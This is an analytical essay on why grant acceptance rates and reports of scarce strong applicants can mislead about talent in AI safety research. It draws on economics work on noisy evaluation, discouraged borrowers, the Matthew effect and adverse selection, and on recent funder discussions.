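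Each group has three unknowns (a bar, an average chance of carrying contraband and a spread around that average), but an observer has only two rates for each group. Simoiu and colleagues made progress by using 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina and assuming that differences between racial groups followed a common pattern across departments. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which on Becker's test suggests bias against white drivers. But the estimated bars suggested bias against black drivers, because officers seemed to search them when the chance of finding contraband was 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers.

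It would be hard to do the same for AI safety grants because there are few funds, each makes at most a few hundred grants a year, and people disagree about which projects succeeded. The result of a car search is known immediately, while conceptual alignment research may take years to prove useful. Funders also rarely learn what a rejected project would have achieved. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, describes the same difficulty in hiring, where employers see only the performance of the people they hired.

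### The Future Fund's 4%

The FTX Future Fund seems to have had a lower bar for funding than the LTFF did in 2023, even though it accepted a much smaller share of applications. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the fund in February 2022, and it shut down that November when FTX collapsed. Its three-week open call attracted over 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69, or about 4%. The LTFF accepted about 22% in 2023, more than five times that rate. Yet an LTFF manager who cited the 4% figure thought the Future Fund's bar had been, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's that year.

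This was one person's judgement, made in passing, and the two funds supported different kinds of project. The Future Fund's open-call grants averaged about $390,000, roughly ten times the LTFF's average. Still, the judgement is plausible given how much money the Future Fund expected to have. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding opportunities it found. The open call used about $27 million. Accepting 22% of the applications would have meant about 374 grants, costing about $146 million at the same average size. Whatever the true state of FTX's finances, the managers believed they could afford far more grants than they made.

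The Future Fund's 4% was therefore probably close to s, the share of applications that its reviewers judged to be above its bar. The LTFF was short of money in 2023, so its 22% depended heavily on its budget. Comparing the two rates means comparing s at one fund with B/(cN) at the other. A fund with a lower bar can easily have the lower rate if its applicants are different, and the Future Fund had set out to attract a wide range of people. It advertised on Twitter, kept the form short and invited readers to start projects from a long list of ideas. It reported a much higher acceptance rate for proposals squarely on its top priorities.

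*Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* states that two people reviewed every application to the open call, and that two or more further experts reviewed most of those that the fund eventually supported, so unread applications don't explain the low acceptance rate. But the managers decided not to run another open call until they had more capacity and a more efficient process, so reviewers were probably short of time and may have misjudged some good proposals among the 96% that were rejected.

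### When evaluators make mistakes

The staff of the invented funds never make mistakes, and people apply whatever their chances. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani 2024) drops both assumptions. In its model, each potential applicant knows how good her own project is. She loses d by applying, mostly in time, and gains v if she wins a grant, so she applies if her chance of winning is at least d/v. The funder sees only a noisy score of each project's quality, and it gives grants to the highest scores until it has spent a fixed budget.

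They prove that, with a fixed budget, noisier assessment always increases the number of applications. Noise makes the chance of winning depend less on merit. Suppose the funder moves its pass mark so that the weakest applicant has the same chance as before. Stronger applicants then win less often, so the funder makes fewer grants than it can afford. To spend the rest of its budget, it has to lower the pass mark, which makes it worthwhile for people with weaker projects to apply.

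An extreme example shows how much noisy assessment could lower the acceptance rate. Suppose that 500 researchers could apply to a fund with money for 20 grants, and that applying costs a tenth of what a grant is worth. If assessment is perfect, only the best 20 researchers apply, because everyone else knows they would lose, and the acceptance rate is 100%. If the scores are pure chance, researchers keep applying until the chance of winning has fallen to one in ten, so 200 apply and the acceptance rate is 10%. The budget, the researchers and their ideas are the same in both cases. *Grantmaking* (Ottaviani, 2020), an earlier version of the model, states the general result that, for a fixed budget, the acceptance rate falls steadily as noise increases.

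A fund with money for 20 grants could accept everyone who applies and still be short of money. A twenty-first researcher may have an excellent project but not apply because she knows that 20 others will beat her, so she won't be counted among the refusals.

The result applies to a funder that spends a fixed budget. If the funder keeps a fixed pass mark and lets its spending vary, noise can raise or lower the number of applications, because it helps people slightly below the pass mark, who may now get lucky, and hurts people slightly above it, who could previously count on a grant. Adda and Ottaviani also consider applicants who are unsure of their own merit. In the case they work out, where merit and errors are normally distributed, noisier assessment still increases applications, but applicants' uncertainty about their own merit reduces them. Both kinds of uncertainty may be large in conceptual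 alignment research, so their combined effect on the number of applications is unclear.

The effect of a bigger budget on the acceptance rate is also unpredictable. In the model, it depends on how merit is distributed among potential applicants, particularly on whether the best are slightly or vastly better than the rest. The direction of the effect depends on the hazard rate, g(θ)/(1 − G(θ)), where g(θ) is the density of people with merit θ and 1 − G(θ) is the share with at least that much. If the hazard rate rises with merit, more money raises the acceptance rate. If it is constant, more money has no effect, and if it falls, more money lowers the acceptance rate.

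A falling hazard rate means a few people are far above everyone else, which Adda and Ottaviani consider natural for scientific talent. In that case, each increase in the budget attracts so many weaker applicants that the average chance of winning drops. They point to the 2009 US economic stimulus, which gave the NIH extra money for grants. Applications to the new competitions rose so much that the success rate fell, as it had after the NIH's budget doubled.

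### Comparing fields

Some funders' rules make comparisons of acceptance rates between fields meaningless. The European Research Council divides its budget between fields in proportion to the applications they receive. If applications in history double relative to other fields, the money for history roughly doubles too. Fields that share a budget this way end up with about the same acceptance rate, whether or not their researchers have equally good ideas.

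Adda and Ottaviani tested their model on a change in this rule. Before 2014 the ERC fixed separate budgets for the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities, so fields competed only within their own group. From 2015 all of them competed for a single budget. The model predicts that a field with noisy assessment attracts more applications, and under this rule more applications bring it more money at the expense of other fields. Fields assessed more noisily than their new competitors should therefore have gained from the change.

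To measure noise, they took about 40,000 reviewers' grades of proposals at the Research Council of Norway and calculated how often reviewers of the same proposal agreed. Agreement was highest in mathematics and the study of the universe, and lowest in cultural studies and history. As predicted, noisier fields gained both applications and money. An increase of one standard deviation in a field's noise raised its applications by 0.4 to 0.6 of a standard deviation and its share of the budget by about half a percentage point, compared with a typical share of 4%. After the reform, funding for the social sciences and humanities grew by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

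The evidence is indirect because the ERC's grades were not available. The test assumes that ERC reviewers disagree about as much as Norway's do in each field, and it uses a text classifier that was right about four times in five to match the Norwegian proposals to the ERC's fields. It still tests the prediction, and the number of applications looks like a poor measure of how many good projects a field has.

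This affects comparisons between conceptual alignment research and experimental work on AI safety. If conceptual proposals are harder to judge, then in the model a fund reserved for them would receive more applications and accept a smaller share than a fund of the same size for experiments, even if both fields had the same number of researchers with equally good projects. This could partly explain the Corrigibility Research Fund's acceptance rate of under 8%. Whether conceptual proposals are harder to judge is an open question. Reviewers of mathematics show high agreement, which suggests that abstract work needn't be harder to judge, but checking the mathematics is only part of judging an alignment proposal.

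The effect on acceptance rates can be even larger when one panel judges both kinds of work. A sensible panel discounts scores it knows are unreliable, so few of the hard-to-judge proposals look outstanding. If only the top few proposals win, most of the grants go to the field that is easier to judge. Adda and Ottaviani offer this as an explanation for why clinical research has a lower success rate than basic research at the NIH, where the same panels assess both. Conceptual researchers who apply to a general AI safety fund could be at the same disadvantage. Their acceptance rate would then be lower than the experimenters' even if their projects were just as good, and an outsider could easily mistake the difference for a lack of talent in the field.

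## Who never applies?

The figures so far leave out potential applicants, people who could do fundable work if funded, who never applied. Some of them don't need a grant or prefer other work. Others are discouraged applicants, who have a worthwhile project but expect a refusal or find applying too much work. If there are many discouraged applicants, a fund may receive few good applications in a field with plenty of good researchers.

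### The decision to apply

The researchers in Adda and Ottaviani's model weigh their chance of winning against the cost of applying. Real researchers have to guess their chances, so the rule becomes

apply if p × v > d,

where p is the chance she thinks she has, v is what the grant is worth to her and d is the cost of applying. The value v is usually much smaller than the grant itself, because she has to do the work and give up whatever she would otherwise have earned.

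A potential applicant can badly misjudge her chances. When an LTFF manager posted rough figures for 2023, someone considering applying replied that they would have guessed success rates ten times lower. The fund had accepted about 22% of applications, so the guess would have been about 2%.

Suppose a researcher with this belief values a grant at $10,000 more than her next-best way of spending the year. Applying takes 20 hours, which she values at $30 each, so it costs her $600. With a 22% chance of winning, an application is worth $2,200 to her and she should apply. If she thinks the chance is 2.2%, an application seems worth only $220, so she doesn't apply and the fund never learns about her. Her project may also be much better than the average application. If her real chance is 50%, not applying costs her $4,400 on average.

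Such mistakes can raise or lower the acceptance rate. Imagine a fund that receives 100 applications and makes 22 grants, while another 20 researchers, each with a 50% chance of clearing the fund's bar, don't apply. If the fund can afford every project above its bar, their applications would have led to about ten more grants, and the rate would have been 32 out of 120, or 27%, instead of 22%. Their absence made the applicants look weaker than the field. If the fund had money for only 22 grants, the rate would have been 18%, and some of the 20 would have replaced weaker grantees.

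One comment on a forum can't show how common such pessimism is. The commenter was at least reading a forum where the fund's managers posted, while many mathematicians who could work on alignment have probably never heard of these funds.

The time it takes to apply also varies a great deal. Ted von Hippel and Courtney von Hippel surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who had sought US government grants for their 2015 paper *To Apply or Not to Apply*. An average proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours and the other investigators 55 hours. At a 20% success rate, researchers write five proposals on average for every grant, which takes 855 hours. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were not more likely to win a grant.

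The von Hippels also considered how many years a researcher can keep applying without winning a grant. Someone who sends two proposals a year, each with a 20% chance, has about a one-in-four chance of winning nothing in three years. They estimated that success rates below about 20% would drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. This was a projection. They surveyed active applicants, so their sample also left out researchers who had given up long before.

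Small AI safety funds ask for much less writing. In the example above, the researcher who put her chance at 2.2% would still have applied if the form had taken her less than about seven hours. A short form therefore means pessimism deters fewer researchers, although it also brings in more hopeless applications. It doesn't help researchers whose main obstacle is something other than the form. The Alignment Project accepted applications only through organisations, so someone working alone had to find an organisation or start one before applying.

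### How economists count discouraged borrowers

Economists who study lending have the same difficulty interpreting loan refusals. If banks turn down few firms, credit may be easy to get, or many firms may have stopped applying.

In 1990, the economist Tullio Jappelli accounted for people who never apply by using a survey that asked American households about loans they had not applied for as well as those they had. Duca and Rosenthal (1990), in *An Econometric Analysis of Borrowing Constraints and Household Debt*, adopted his definition. They counted a household as constrained if a lender had refused it or lent it less than it wanted, and it had not then succeeded with another lender. They also counted households that had not applied because they expected a refusal. In the 1983 survey, about 20% of all households were constrained, and 30% of those under 35.

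Duca and Rosenthal then estimated how much the constrained young households would have liked to borrow. They worked out how debt varied with household characteristics among unconstrained borrowers, adjusted for likely differences between the two groups, and compared the predictions with the constrained households' actual debt. Only about half of the constrained households would have held substantially more debt. Similarly, a count of discouraged researchers would be a poor measure of lost research unless someone also asked what each would have done with a grant.

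*A Theory of Discouraged Borrowers* (Kon and Storey, 2003) introduced the term "discouraged borrower" for a good firm that doesn't apply for a bank loan because it expects the bank to refuse. In the paper's model, the number of these firms depends on how often banks misjudge applicants, how much it costs to apply, and how much more a moneylender charges than a bank. A researcher's equivalent of the moneylender is whatever she would do without the grant. Discouragement is greatest when banks have some information about which borrowers are good, but not perfect information. If banks judged perfectly, a good firm would have no reason to fear a refusal. Conceptual alignment research may be in this middle range, since evaluators can learn something from a proposal but can easily disagree about its worth.

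Surveys of small firms find many that wanted loans but don't appear in banks' records because they never applied. *Do Firms Get the Financing They Want?* (Levenson and Willard, 2000) found that 2.14% of small American firms failed to get the money they applied for in 1987–88. It estimated that another 4.22% had been discouraged from applying, so records of loan applications would have missed two-thirds of the firms that went without. *The latent demand for bank debt* (Freel, Carter and colleagues, 2012) also found twice as many discouraged firms as refused ones in Britain.

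By contrast, Chandler (2010) found 160 refused firms and only 62 discouraged ones in a 2004 Canadian survey, even though the second group included firms put off by a difficult or lengthy application. Multiplying the number of refused grant applicants by a standard figure is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many others stayed away.

Treating everyone who doesn't apply as discouraged would be even worse. In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026), 23% of firms had applied for a bank loan, and the most common reason for not applying was having enough money already. Many mathematicians with a secure university salary could give the same reason for not applying for an alignment grant.

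*Who is Credit Constrained Among Denied or Discouraged Borrowers?* (2012) finds that even Jappelli's more careful definition labels some households borrowing for durable goods as constrained when they aren't. For these loans, the measure mostly reflects how hard the borrower shopped around. Applied to grants, it would count a researcher who gave up after one refusal as lacking money, just like one whom every relevant funder had turned down, although the first might only have needed to try again.

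### Researchers who stop applying

A refusal can discourage an applicant from applying again. *Dynamic Discouraged Borrowers* proposes that firms learn from their dealings with lenders, so some of the firms now not applying for loans are ones that a bank recently refused. It is hard to test whether this happens in science by comparing grant winners with losers, because the losers may have had weaker projects and been right to stop applying.

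The main Dutch research funder awards early-career grants of €250,000 strictly in order of evaluation scores. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so which of them wins is close to chance. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers to see who later applied for the funder's mid-career grant.

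Among the narrow winners, 59% applied for the later grant and 26% won it, compared with 40% and 10% of the narrow losers. The losers were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. Publications and citations didn't differ sharply between the two groups before or after the first competition, so the early grant doesn't seem to have made its winners more productive. But after eight years, the narrow winners had received an average of about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers.

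The lower application rate explains only part of the difference. Among those who applied, about 44% of earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of earlier losers. If 59% of the losers had applied and a quarter of those applicants had succeeded, about 15% of the losers would have won the later grant instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap. This assumes that the losers who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did, which nobody can check.

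The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders to study how they award money, examined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports that people who won early funding were more likely to win again, mainly because they applied more often. Among researchers near the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of those refused won a later grant. In the study's statistical model, a typical researcher had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning a grant and 29% after being refused one.

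That gap is much smaller than the Dutch one, and it may be exaggerated. RoRI's researchers could follow people only within a single funder, so someone who switched to another would look discouraged. The effect was also weaker at Canada's health research agency, possibly in part because it offers bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who narrowly miss out.

Bol and colleagues, and Vincent Traag, who led the RoRI study, suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. This would take little effort and would correct p directly. Applicants who receive only a refusal can't tell whether they missed by one place or came last. Small funds with a numerical bar, as the LTFF had, could easily share scores, though a score is less useful when the managers never refined it.

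Equal success rates can also hide the fact that some people have stopped applying. Ley and Hamilton, in *The gender gap in NIH grant applications* (2008), reported that many qualified women stop seeking NIH grants late in their postdoctoral years or early in their first faculty jobs. That year, women and men had the same success rate, 23%, for the R01, the NIH's standard research grant. But UC Davis ADVANCE's *Participation of Women in NIH Extramural Programs* reports that women's share of applicants generally fell from the early-career programmes to the senior ones.

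Those figures compare different people at different career stages in a single year. Fewer women entered biomedical science in earlier decades, so some of the decline would have appeared even if nobody had stopped applying. An analyst would need to follow the same people over time to separate the two causes.

EASE's *Gender gap in social-science funding* (2015) summarises a study by Boyle and colleagues that found little difference between male and female social scientists in how often they applied, how often they succeeded or how much they received. The study could reach this conclusion because it looked at application rates as well as success rates. Calculating an application rate requires counting the people who could have applied. AI safety funders would struggle to make that count for conceptual research, because potential applicants include people in mathematics, philosophy and computer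 science who don't yet think of themselves as alignment researchers.

### Do the weak or the strong stay away?

Discouragement might be useful. If people who know their projects are weak don't apply, they save themselves and the funder the work of writing and reading those applications.

The evidence from lending partly supports this. Han, Fraser and Storey (2009), in *Are good or bad borrowers discouraged from applying for loans?*, found that riskier American firms were more likely to be discouraged, especially when they had long relationships with their lenders. They concluded that discouragement was an efficient form of self-rationing. Chandler, studying Canadian firms, similarly thought that discouraged owners were realistic about their chances. Their firms had about three employees on average, while applicants had 13. But small firms aren't necessarily bad borrowers, and only ten of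 the 62 discouraged firms in his study supplied financial figures that would have helped to judge whether they were.

There are signs of the same sorting among scientists. In RoRI's data, researchers who reapplied after an early refusal had a higher citation impact between applications than those who reapplied after an early success. RoRI's explanation is that refused researchers tend to reapply only if their work has gone well, while funded researchers are more likely to reapply however their work has gone. If so, the difference need not mean that refusal made them better researchers.

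Grant applicants, however, have to predict something different from what borrowers do. A bank wants borrowers who will repay, and a firm's owner can judge fairly well from the accounts whether the firm will. A researcher has to predict what the funder will like. If evaluators undervalue some kind of research, the people who do it will correctly expect to lose and won't apply. Their decision is sensible for them, but it removes projects according to the evaluators' taste, whether or not that taste is good.

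Able researchers also tend to have better alternatives. Suppose an engineer earns $250,000 at an AI company and would take a pay cut of up to $150,000 to spend a year on conceptual alignment research. She needs at least $100,000, so she wouldn't apply for an $80,000 grant even if she were certain to get it. She would apply for a $110,000 grant if she thought her chances were reasonable. When only the smaller grant is available, she isn't discouraged in Kon and Storey's sense, because fear of rejection isn't what stops her. The fund would have to offer larger grants to attract her, but its acceptance rate doesn't show this because she never applies.

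If outside pay rises with research ability, a fund that offers modest stipends will lose a larger share of its best potential applicants than of its mediocre ones. But research ability and earning power don't always go together. A philosopher with an excellent idea about corrigibility may have few well-paid alternatives, while a good software engineer may have many and no talent for theory. Outside pay is probably a bigger obstacle to recruiting people who could do experiments or theory at a large company.

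The Dutch results are the best evidence that some of the missing projects are good. The narrow losers had been rated almost as highly as the researchers who were funded, yet a smaller share of them applied again. This evidence covers only researchers close to the cut-off, so we can learn little from it about people who would have scored far below.

Self-selection can do a lot of harm even when it removes mostly weak projects. A hypothetical field has 100 potential applicants, 30 of them with good projects. If 50 people with weak projects and 10 with good ones don't apply, the fund receives 40 applications, half of them good. Its managers would have reason to be pleased with that share, which is higher than the 30% in the field as a whole, but they would never see a third of the good projects.

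Funders can sometimes attract people who would not otherwise apply by changing how they select proposals. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small research grants by lottery among proposals its assessors judged good enough. It later reported a more diverse group of applicants. One plausible reason is that some researchers had thought a panel would never choose them over better-known rivals, and the lottery gave them an equal chance if their proposals met the standard.

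A more varied pool isn't necessarily stronger. Drawing lots among acceptable proposals also improves the prospects of people who only just meet the standard, and Adda and Ottaviani's model predicts that they will apply more when merit counts for less. The assessors' scores for the new applicants would be better evidence of the pool's strength than the number of new applicants. Even with those scores, the Academy's other publicity and changes in universities could have affected who applied.

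### Applicants who change their projects

Some people apply with the project they think the funder wants instead of their best one. The records count them as applicants but don't show the project they left out.

A survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants gives an idea of how common this might be. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and others started the programme in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly. Its organisers asked the scientists what they would do if they could spend their existing research money however they liked. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), by Collison, Cowen and Patrick Hsu, reports that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot", more than 60% would work outside their usual field, and 44% would pursue more ideas that other people considered unlikely.

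The respondents may have overstated how much they would change their research, because they had just received flexible money from the people asking and the budget in the question was hypothetical. Even if only half of them meant it, many scientists who look well funded were not doing the research they would have chosen first. An ordinary funder would count them as successes in its statistics.

Credit researchers have noticed the same gap. *Borrowing constraints and the Survey of Consumer Finances* argues that households may take lenders' limits into account when deciding how much to ask for. A family that wanted $20,000 but asked for $10,000 and got it counts as unconstrained under Jappelli's definition. To detect the constraint, researchers would have to ask how much the family had wanted before considering what a bank would lend.

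In AI safety, a theorist who reads a funder's call for proposals with clear, tangible outputs might drop her work on corrigibility and propose tests of current language models instead. If enough theorists do this, the funder will receive more experimental proposals and fewer conceptual ones, and may conclude that hardly anyone wants to do conceptual research, when in fact the theorists changed their proposals to fit its call.

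Some of these changes are improvements. A researcher who has to explain what her theorem would be useful for may realize that she should work on a different one. Giving up her first-choice project is a loss only if it would have been better than the one she proposed, so surveys of researchers' preferences will overstate the damage.

### Projects that other funders have refused

A new fund has a different problem, because its applicants include people established funders have already turned down. Economists call this adverse selection, which arises when one side of a deal knows less than the other and so gets a worse set of offers than it expected.

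In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang describes anonymised cases, mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). One academic proposed safety research that seemed new and promising, in an area that none of the fund's managers knew. A scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the idea was already a common line of inquiry there. Other applicants had received an earlier grant and produced nothing, or had produced work that the managers thought mediocre. Some cases involved credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. Other funders later supported many of these projects, sometimes without knowing about the earlier refusal.

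Suppose 100 projects are looking for money and 30 of them are good. Established funders support 24 of the good ones and, by mistake, seven of the weak ones. If the remaining 69 apply to a new fund, only six of them, or 9%, will be good. Managers who take these applicants as a fair sample of the field will think good researchers are much scarcer than they are.

The result depends on why the other funders refused. If they had chosen perfectly but could afford only ten grants, 20 of the remaining 90 projects would be good, or 22%. This is closer to the LTFF's situation in the summer of 2023, when it put on hold some projects it considered worth paying for. A new donor could have found good projects then among the unfunded ones. Considering people who had never applied anywhere would improve the donor's odds further, because no funder had yet picked out the best of them.

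A new fund can't easily find out why another funder turned an applicant down. According to Zhang, the LTFF often kept its reasons private because they rested on confidential information, would take too long to write up or would amount to a public attack on someone with little power. Publishing them could also lead other funders to copy the LTFF's judgement and could put promising people off applying. A funder that tried to reduce adverse selection by publishing its reasons for refusals might therefore discourage more people from applying.

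Secrecy about rejections also leads some donors to fund projects by mistake. Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had paid for a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could move faster. In some of those cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Funders can also be wrong to refuse a grant. Zhang was investigating doubts about one applicant's history when he learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If every funder had been as cautious, the project might have received no money.

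How much a new funder should worry about this depends on how bad the worst projects are. In the comments on Zhang's essay, Austin, who was making grants at Manifund, compared this kind of funding to investing in very young companies, where one great success can make up for many failures. He imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest do nothing. Funding them all would yield +600, and a careful funder that missed the one success would do worse. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do wider harm, for example by paying someone to spread dangerous information. Austin also considered a case with two projects at +1,000 and three at −1,000, in which funding everything would yield −1,000.

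Scott Alexander asked in the same discussion why grantmakers didn't ask one another about applicants in a private channel. Zhang replied that they were working on something like it, and that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information for about a year. Sharing information should help a new fund avoid people with a record of fraud. But another commenter objected that many of Zhang's examples depended on one person's judgement of the research, and that other funders ought to judge it for themselves. Once funders share such judgements, several may reject an applicant whose work only one of them has properly assessed.

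## What has a funder observed when it reports few strong applicants?

When funders leave money unspent or reject most applicants, they often explain that they received few strong applications. This can mean four things. There may be few people who could do the work. There may be many, but few of them applied. Many may have applied, but the funder couldn't tell that they were good. Or the funder may have recognized that they were good, but had no plans to fund the work they proposed.

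Suppose G people could do good work in a field, and a share *a* of them apply to a funder. The funder recognises a share *r* of those as good, and a share *f* of the people it recognises suit its plans. The number of strong applicants it reports is then

strong applicants = G × a × r × f.

A funder that reports ten strong applicants might work in a field with only ten able people, all of whom applied and suited its plans. It would also report ten if the field had 100 able people, half of them applied, the funder recognised half of those, and 40% of the ones it recognised suited its plans. In the second case, the funder loses at most 60% of the remaining people at any one stage, but it ends up with only a tenth of the able people in the field.

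The funder can count its applications and the ones it liked, but it can't observe G, a or r directly. The right remedy depends on which of them is low. Training programmes raise G, while publicity and larger grants raise a. Better assessors raise r, and a funder can raise f just by widening its plans. The formula leaves out weak applicants whom the funder mistakes for strong ones. A funder that is easily impressed could therefore report more strong applicants than it has.

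A funder can easily mistake poor fit for a lack of talent. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, gives the example of a firm that makes software for tracking the genetics of rare cattle breeds and would ideally hire a programmer who understands cow breeding. Hardly anyone has both skills, but that doesn't mean programmers are scarce. Similarly, a funder that wants a corrigibility theorist who can also manage a team of engineers could search for a long time, even in a field with plenty of theorists.

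### Coefficient Giving's missing applications

In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field still had many critical gaps for which Coefficient Giving had not received good applications. For example, he wanted someone to start a credible scorecard of AI companies, and others to develop ways to verify that parties keep to an agreement about AI. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects like these.

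Muehlhauser observed that few good proposals arrived for the particular projects he had in mind. An excellent proposal on another subject would not have changed that. His observation also doesn't show how many people could run a scorecard of AI companies, because someone well suited to it might work at a consumer magazine and never have heard of Coefficient Giving. None of his examples is conceptual alignment research, so his post is weak evidence that good theorists are scarce.

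According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications. A shortage of good applications therefore matters less to it than it would to a fund like the LTFF, and people with good projects may have less reason to apply.

Scott Alexander objected in the comments that known organisations could use more money, but Muehlhauser was mostly describing groups that didn't exist yet. Muehlhauser gave four explanations for existing groups' funding gaps, and none was a lack of good people. Plans that fell below Coefficient Giving's bar could still be worthwhile, but less so than other uses of the money.

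The commenter Aaron Scher described four situations a funder might face, depending on whether money and strong applicants were each plentiful or scarce. He thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but too few obviously strong applicants. Another commenter, Jay K, thought both might be plentiful, and that restrictions on what a funder may support could explain why the money wasn't being spent. Donors may limit overheads or rule out subjects, and a funder may avoid a good project that could damage its reputation. Applicants turned down for these reasons were good enough but didn't suit the funder.

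### When the funder has too few staff

A shortage of staff at a funder can look like a shortage of money or talent. One former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait for months and then get refused, mostly because the team lacked the time to evaluate them. An applicant in that position may well conclude that the funder couldn't afford the project. Meanwhile, the funder's staff feel confident about only a few projects, so good people seem hard to find.

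Staff time can even change how many strong applications there are. Suppose a grantmaker receives 60 applications that take ten hours each to assess. Ten are ready to fund, and another 20 come from able people with badly designed plans that she could fix in 40 hours each. With 600 hours, she can only assess the applications, and she reports ten strong ones. With 1,400 hours, she can also fix all 20 flawed plans and report 30 strong applications from the same pool of applicants.

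Outsiders can't easily tell how many grantmakers would be enough. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers. That is 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten, and he thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the calculation left out people who would join the field if funded, and that the team felt more constrained by finding and evaluating projects than by money. Abramovitch answered that this might only mean that money was plentiful, in which case some grantmakers should leave to do research or run projects themselves.

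His ratio is weak evidence, because both of his figures were rough and grants can take anywhere from an afternoon to months. But he is right that a funder having more money than its staff can spend doesn't prove that another grantmaker would do more good than another researcher.

Investigating each grant less would let the same staff do more, and it would cost less than hiring. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this instead. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving for another funder, replied in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

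By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025.

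This is fairly good evidence that slow procedures had been holding back spending. If the organisation had run out of projects it liked, faster approval would not have helped much. It is weaker evidence that many good applicants had been waiting, because much of the growth came from larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. One gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. A funder can multiply its spending this way without assessing many more applicants. Coefficient Giving was also hiring that year, and it may have become willing to fund projects it would once have refused.

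Lighter investigation has drawbacks too. One commenter thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and cited it as a reason for care. Jay K pointed out that legal risk and administrative costs grow roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. If so, 100 grants of $50,000 to individual theorists cost far more to administer than one grant of $5 million to an institute, even if nobody investigates any of them. A funder short of staff then has a reason to prefer the institute, regardless of how good the theorists are.

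### Searching for people who haven't applied

Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders as well as grantmakers were scarce, but argued that grantmakers could find more founders by spending more time looking. Much of his organisation's success in starting projects had come from finding people outside its immediate networks who then built large new organisations.

If he is right, those founders could already do the work but had not applied. That would mean good applications were scarce more because people had not heard of the opportunity, or had not thought of starting an organisation, than because few people could run one.

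The search adds talent to AI safety only if it brings in founders from outside the field. Recruiting a manager from a car company would do that, but recruiting a researcher from an alignment team gives the field a founder and takes away a researcher. Buhl, who had done some work helping new organisations start, had trouble finding talented people who weren't already doing something equally good. People outside Coefficient Giving's immediate networks could still have been working in AI safety.

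Scher thought the decision to hire more grantmakers depended mainly on how often these searches succeed. He expected the searches to be very hard, because building up a field usually is, and wondered whether ordinary training programmes would be a better use of the money. He also said that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity. Muehlhauser described strong success but didn't say how many searches had failed or how many hours each one took. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare the cost of finding a founder with the cost of training one.

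Searching also took staff away from reading applications. The open call that Coefficient Giving closed to free its staff was apparently the one for work on AI governance, which ended on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* that it was excited about the applications it had funded so far, so the pool had contained at least some strong proposals.

When a funder closes an open call, it learns much less about people its staff don't already know. Suppose the call used to bring in 100 applications a year, 15 of them good. After it closes, staff receive five proposals a year from acquaintances, two of them good. Staff can truthfully report that good proposals have become rare, although the number of people able to write one hasn't changed. If the funder accepts all the good proposals and no others, its acceptance rate rises from 15% to 40%. Coefficient Giving should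 regain some of this information through Project Tailwind, its new call for founders, at least about people who want to start an organisation.

### Many applicants and few hires

Coefficient Giving also struggled to recruit grantmakers. Muehlhauser wrote in his post that it had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. In June, a commenter posted what he described as a rejection email from the same round, which cited over 1,500 applications. Nobody from Coefficient Giving confirmed the figure in the discussion, and it seems to include applications for jobs in biosecurity as well as AI.

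An organisation can receive 1,500 applications and want to hire only five of the applicants, so the number doesn't show that the shortage was imaginary, as the commenter thought. But it does make it important to know how the organisation decided who was suitable. Muehlhauser had explained that hiring rounds often ended with too few people above the bar, as far as his team could tell from the limited time that it and the candidates had spent. His count of strong candidates therefore depended partly on r in the formula, the share of good people whom a short selection process can recognise.

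Muehlhauser gave managers' lack of time as one reason for not hiring the next-best candidates, since somebody has to supervise them. One commenter replied that Coefficient Giving should then hire more managers. By his account, the lack of managers contributed to the shortage of grantmakers, which slowed the search for founders. It could therefore also have been an indirect reason that some research proposals went unread.

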